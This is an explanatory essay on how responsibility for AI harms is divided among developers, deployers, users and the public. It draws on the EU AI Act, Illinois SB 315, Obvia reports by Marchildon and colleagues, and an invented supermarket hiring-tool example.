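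The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides duties in the most detail. For high-risk systems, the provider (usually the developer) must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. A deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Providers must also help overseers stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, the same problem as with Copilot. But an ordinary AI office assistant is usually not a high-risk system, so these rules would not cover most of the work that worried Marchildon and colleagues.

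Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which are heavier for the most powerful models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is close to the administrative sanction that the 2024 authors wanted. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed easing the Act's burdens with later deadlines and lighter duties for smaller firms.

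Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws for developers of the most advanced AI models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 and New York enacted its RAISE Act that December, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Both laws centre on disclosure and incident reports. Neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that laws like these rely on documents the developers write themselves.

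Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out the law's terms. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial stake in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger. OpenAI endorsed the law, according to Crowell & Moring.

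The audit comes close to what Marchildon and colleagues asked for in 2024, but they wanted auditors to verify compliance with legal rules. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own standards. A company with modest promises could therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious promises. Marchildon's older objection to corporate responsibility applies here too, because the company still largely defines its own duty.

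The Illinois sanctions also fall short of the 2024 proposal. The attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. The state agency in charge has a quicker procedure, with penalties of $1,000 a day after a hearing, but only for matters such as failing to file a registration statement. People who suffer harm can't sue under the Illinois or New York acts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, although they may have claims under other laws. SB 315 is about catastrophes, which it defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so it wouldn't help the woman with the missed tumour.

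### How do you measure power, and who caused the harm?

A legislature that wanted to follow the 2024 rule would first have to measure power. The Illinois law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It helps that regulators can check these figures, but Marchildon and colleagues see power more broadly. No single number captures both the resources they mention, which are computing capacity, talent, data and money, and the influence these give companies over citizens, schools and more traditional businesses.

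An actor can also have much more power over some people than over others. A small firm that screens job applicants with a chatbot has almost no influence over the future of AI, but it has a lot over the people who need the job. If legislators looked only at size, the firm would owe very little. It makes more sense to say that it owes little to society at large but a good deal to its applicants. The authors' position allows this reading, since they want rules to vary with context and reject any single solution for all uses of AI.

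The rule can also protect small deployers from excessive burdens. Antoine Guilmain, a lawyer who also teaches at the Université de Sherbrooke, gave the Chambre des communes committee the example of a CrossFit gym owner in the village of Saint-Louis-du-Ha! Ha! who wants to use AI to give members feedback on their movements. Guilmain said that under the EU Act the owner would need conformity assessments, documentation, written policies and perhaps an incident register. This probably overstates the burden, because the Act reserves most of these duties for high-risk systems and puts the conformity assessment mainly on the provider. But Guilmain is right that paperwork is hardest on small organisations, and a rule based on power would put most of it on the company that made the software.

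The harder problem is that the rule can be used to decide who should do more, but not to identify who caused a particular harm. The developer of the cancer program may not be to blame for the missed tumour, even if it is far richer than the hospital. It may have warned that the program was unreliable for some groups, and the hospital may have ignored the warning.

Marchildon and colleagues have no general method for deciding such cases. According to their legal chapter, the main difficulty in the EU's drafts is working out who is responsible along a complicated chain of suppliers and users. The chapter describes an answer based on roles, in which a deployer or distributor who gives a general-purpose system a risky purpose would take on the responsibilities of a high-risk provider. This usefully supplements the rule because it depends on what each party did with the system rather than on size.

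Their forward-looking duties could also help an investigator work out what went wrong, because audits and compulsory reports leave a record of what a developer knew and when. The EU's new product liability directive similarly connects knowledge and blame. It applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove negligence, and a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer may try to rebut this. The developer of the cancer program would then have to disclose its records or start the case at a disadvantage.

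## Can responsibility be shared without being diluted?

Audits, fines and liability rules give a company reasons to avoid harm. They help less when an engineer is choosing a system's goals or a clinic is deciding whether it needs the system. For decisions like these, Marchildon and colleagues rely on ethics as a continuing process of collaborative reflection, inquiry and evaluation. They want this process to include the people the system may affect, and write that it now often involves only developers, experts and sometimes regulators.

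They want this process to complement the law. Before a law exists, people can ask what it should protect, and later whether it needs reform. An organisation also has to choose among the options the law permits. The ethics chapter of Obvia's 2025 status report gives the example of a health service that wants better relations between doctors and patients. It could install a chatbot, but paying doctors for longer consultations might work better.

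Marchildon and colleagues also suggest exploring laws with a "reflexive requirement", an idea from the Quebec legal scholars Louise Lalonde and Stéphane Bernatchez. Under such a law, those who must obey a rule help to produce it. If AI companies must obey the rule, helping to produce it gives them the influence over public problems that Marchildon warned about in 2016, unless other people have a real say too.

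*Former à l'éthique en organisation* (Lacroix, Marchildon and Bégin, 2017), a book on ethics training, helps to explain why ethics can't replace the law. It treats ethics as reflection on the ways a society regulates conduct, not as one more way of regulating it. On this definition, a company that offers an ethics board instead of accepting a law has misunderstood what ethics is for.

### Controlling conduct and building capacity

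Marchildon and colleagues want to combine legal control with measures that build people's capacity to act. The difference is visible in education, where a school can try to catch and punish students who hand in essays written by ChatGPT, or it can teach them when using AI is legitimate and change its assignments. Marchildon and colleagues report that schools were moving from a repressive approach to a preventive one.

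The authors think different groups lack different capacities. Members of the public, including the young and the old, need to understand AI well enough to discuss it. Regulators and public decision-makers often know too little about the technology. Developers know the technology but may lack the ethical competence to consider what society needs from it. The authors expect schools and workplaces to do much of the teaching. They add that by teaching, these institutions could regain some power over AI and the companies that sell it, instead of seeing themselves as its victims.

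In practice the two kinds of measure depend on each other. A worker who has learned to recognise discrimination can't do much about it if her employer can dismiss her for speaking up.

### Competence without power

In 2017, Marchildon published a solo article on ethical competence, "Le pouvoir de déployer la compétence éthique" ("The power to deploy ethical competence"). The title distinguishes having the competence from being in a position to use it. A book Marchildon wrote with Lacroix and Bégin the same year examines how competence and power are connected. Ouedraogo and Samandoulgou (2025) quote several of the book's main passages in *Éthique et rapports de pouvoir en milieu de travail*.

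Lacroix and colleagues argue that ethics training inevitably raises questions about authority, because workers who discuss how to apply the organisation's norms begin to take part, even if modestly, in managing power. Managers may have to rethink how they organise work. Lacroix and colleagues therefore want the training itself to address authority and power.

They describe power as "transactional", meaning that everyone in an organisation, not just those with official positions, exercises some of it. How much each person exercises varies with the situation. They approve of what they call "power with", which people share. It helps people use their ethical competence, and it also grows out of their doing so. Sharing power this way leaves each person some "power to" act, change things and relationships, and take account of everyone's needs.

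If this is right, people who never have a say get little practice at ethical judgement, and their managers can then use their inexperience as a reason not to consult them.

Ouedraogo and Samandoulgou, two philosophers in Burkina Faso, conclude from the book that managers should give staff enough freedom in difficult situations to feel responsible for the organisation. They also recommend an "open door" policy that lets people take complaints to the top, partly because it would reduce union activity. Marchildon and her 2024 co-authors would probably object to that reason, since they want unions to examine AI before it takes over their members' tasks. The policy is useful, but an employee who complains alone depends on the goodwill of whoever hears her, and she may feel responsible for the organisation without having any power to change its decision.

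Marchildon has kept working on this subject outside AI. The 2023 conference paper *Penser les liens entre l'éthique et le pouvoir* examines the links between ethics and power in fair trade.

### The questionnaire and an invented hiring tool

Her most practical contribution to ethics as a process is a questionnaire for the people who design, operate and manage AI systems ("AIS"). It appears in *Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux, 2021). Obvia published an English translation in 2025. The questions follow the Montreal Declaration's ten principles, which include well-being, privacy, equity, democratic participation, prudence and responsibility.

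The questions are open-ended, so a team can't answer them by ticking boxes. The guide was created as part of participatory research, and the researchers intended to keep revising it as practitioners used it. But in presenting the guide, Obvia doesn't say which organisations have used it or whether any of them changed a system as a result. The guide is also meant for insiders, so job applicants or patients will affect the answers only if the team decides to ask them.

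The company and the questions in the following example are invented. The questions follow the theme of the Declaration's responsibility principle but do not come from the guide.

A supermarket chain buys a program that ranks job applicants by how closely they resemble past employees who stayed a long time. A recruiter called Nadia notices that applicants with gaps in their work history end up near the bottom. Some had been ill or at home with young children.

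The vendor defined a good employee by length of service because it was easy to measure, and the chain's personnel director accepted this. Neither asked the staff or any applicants. If they had, someone might have pointed out the problem with gaps before the chain bought the program.

On paper, Nadia makes the final decision. But she receives 300 applications for a job and has time to read only 20, so the program has in effect rejected the other 280.

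Nadia has already shown ethical competence by noticing the gaps. To act on them, she also needs time to investigate, access to the vendor's test results, and either the authority to suspend the ranking or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

The director should answer to a rejected applicant, because she can drop the program. Nadia would have to defend a measure she didn't choose and can't change. The vendor should answer for its testing and for any weakness it knew about and didn't disclose. Nadia is still responsible for reporting what she saw and for reading the applications she says she has read.

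Everyone in this example, including applicants, should take part in the discussion, but each decision is still somebody's responsibility. The chain should write down who is responsible for each decision before it starts using the program, because afterwards everyone involved will have a reason to remember it differently.

### Who chooses the values?

AI developers use "alignment" to mean making a system act in accordance with human goals and values. Marchildon and colleagues object to companies deciding alone what those values are. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Although people rate the answers, OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable content. The authors want an inclusive, democratic debate about this, involving both the people who will use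 the systems and the people they will be used on.

They also want developers to rely on principles and methods that the public has already debated. They count a few hundred ethical charters and declarations, and nearly 700 tools in a catalogue kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. But having so many options gives companies a lot of discretion. In the law chapter of Obvia's 2025 report, Vincent Gautrais, Anne-Sophie Hulin and Sébastien Gambs warn that where standards are vague, a company can pick whichever measure of fairness suits it best. For example, the vendor of the hiring program might show that the program selects men and women at equal rates, but never mention applicants who have been ill.

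Marchildon and colleagues also extend alignment to how companies sell their systems. A model could give acceptable answers even if its developer had released it too early or concealed how it works. They therefore judge OpenAI's commercial conduct against values common in charters, such as prudence, transparency and well-being. On transparency, they cite a 2023 study by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues that scored OpenAI at 47%.

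This stretches the word a long way, and an engineer might reply that marketing has nothing to do with whether a model follows its instructions. But marketing is worth including because developers have much more control over what they promise customers than over what a model will do. If the vendor tells the supermarket that its program needs no supervision, it is easier to assign responsibility for that choice than for an unexpected ranking.

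### If everyone takes part, is anyone answerable?

Psychologists have experimental evidence that people do less when they think others could act. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students take part in a discussion over an intercom, during which one participant seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. In an AI project with twenty participants, each could likewise assume that somebody else has checked for bias.

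The students, however, were strangers without assigned roles, and an organisation can assign roles. What people are sharing also matters. Compensation is a fixed sum, so every extra contributor reduces what the others pay, but duties to prevent harm aren't divided this way. A hospital's duty to monitor a diagnostic program doesn't reduce the developer's duty to test it, and patients are safer if both do their part.

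The 2024 Obvia report protects against dilution in a similar way. It leaves compulsory audits and sanctions in place however many people join the discussion, so a developer can't defend itself by saying that it consulted widely. This works well for companies, but its implications for the public are less clear. If responsibility grows with power, a citizens' panel that can only comment on a system has very little responsibility, while a panel that could veto the system ought to answer to someone for its decisions. Marchildon and colleagues want citizens to help steer AI, but they don't say who those citizens would answer to.

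The ethics chapter of the 2025 report, which Marchildon oversaw with two others, includes a related hypothetical case in which a hospital ethics committee consults an AI tool trained on moral theories and the standard principles of medical ethics. The tool might apply these principles too rigidly to a complicated case, which raises the question of what the doctor or ethicist would then be responsible for. The chapter calls for humans to always take part in the decision, but it doesn't divide the responsibility among them. When an ethics committee only advises, as is normal, the doctor who can accept or reject the advice should answer for the treatment, and the committee should answer for how carefully it examined the tool's recommendation.

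### When consultation becomes a façade

Marchildon and colleagues themselves warn that people may come to see ethical discussions as empty talk and "sham consultations" unless the discussions lead to real changes in AI systems. They think this would increase scepticism about both the technology and the experts who support it.

Other chapters of the 2025 report suggest that this danger already exists. Gautrais, Hulin and Gambs write that calls for participation too often serve to limit government action and justify market interests. The researchers who studied work find that companies praise a "human-centered" approach but rarely consult workers about AI. Lyse Langlois, who heads Obvia, writes in her introduction that ethical frameworks may become cosmetic without common guidelines, training and accountability.

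A 2023 experiment shows how hard it can be to tell consultation from a façade. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a small model on the result. The public's principles overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. The new model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

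The exercise showed that public input can shape a model, and it changed a commercial product, so it was more than a façade. But the change was small. Anthropic decided which of the public's principles to adopt, and it consulted only Americans about a product for the whole world.

Judging a consultation by whether the system changed is useful but imperfect, since participants may approve of what they see, and a company can advertise a trivial concession. It would help if organisers promised in advance to answer every recommendation and give reasons for any they reject. Outsiders could then judge those reasons, as Marchildon and colleagues want.

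### Leaving the ethics to the user

Participation can also become a burden. In a 2024 article in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon and Gavin Victor describe "ethics dumping" in AI. The term comes from research ethics, where it refers to researchers from rich countries running studies in poorer ones that they couldn't run at home. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor argue that AI developers and regulators similarly unload ethical responsibilities onto users and communities poorly equipped for them. This happens, for example, when guidelines are too broad to act on, or when an institution adopts a system without assessing its ethical implications.

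Schools were in much this position in 2023. Marchildon and colleagues cite a UNESCO survey of 450 schools and universities, fewer than 10% of which had policies or formal guidance on generative AI. In the others, individual teachers presumably had to decide for themselves what to allow. Doctors can face a subtler version of this problem. According to the ethics chapter of the 2025 report, medical transcription tools could let companies combine clinical data with pharmaceutical marketing and so influence which drugs doctors prescribe. Doctors must protect their patients' confidentiality, but they don't always know what data a tool collects or why. The chapter concludes that patients' consent is not enough and that regulators need to strengthen their oversight.

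By contrast, a critique of the Montreal Declaration in the *McGill Law Journal* argues for spreading responsibility beyond developers. The two concerns are compatible. The supermarket chain's director isn't a developer, but she chose the program and can stop using it, so it is reasonable to give her more responsibility. Making Nadia responsible without giving her the time or authority to act would be dumping responsibility on her. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor take a similar position, since their remedies include giving users more power and making accountability clear.

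Responsibility is hardest to share with the public without diluting it. In 2024, Marchildon and colleagues called their last chapter an appeal to "vigilance and action". A year later, Gautrais, Hulin and Gambs criticised the growing use of words like "vigilance" in legislation, because such words suggest that individuals should deal with problems that society would handle better collectively. This criticism applies less to Marchildon and colleagues than it would to a legislature, since they also ask for legal controls. But Canada has not passed the AI law they wanted, so for now Canadians have to rely more on their own vigilance than on legal protection.
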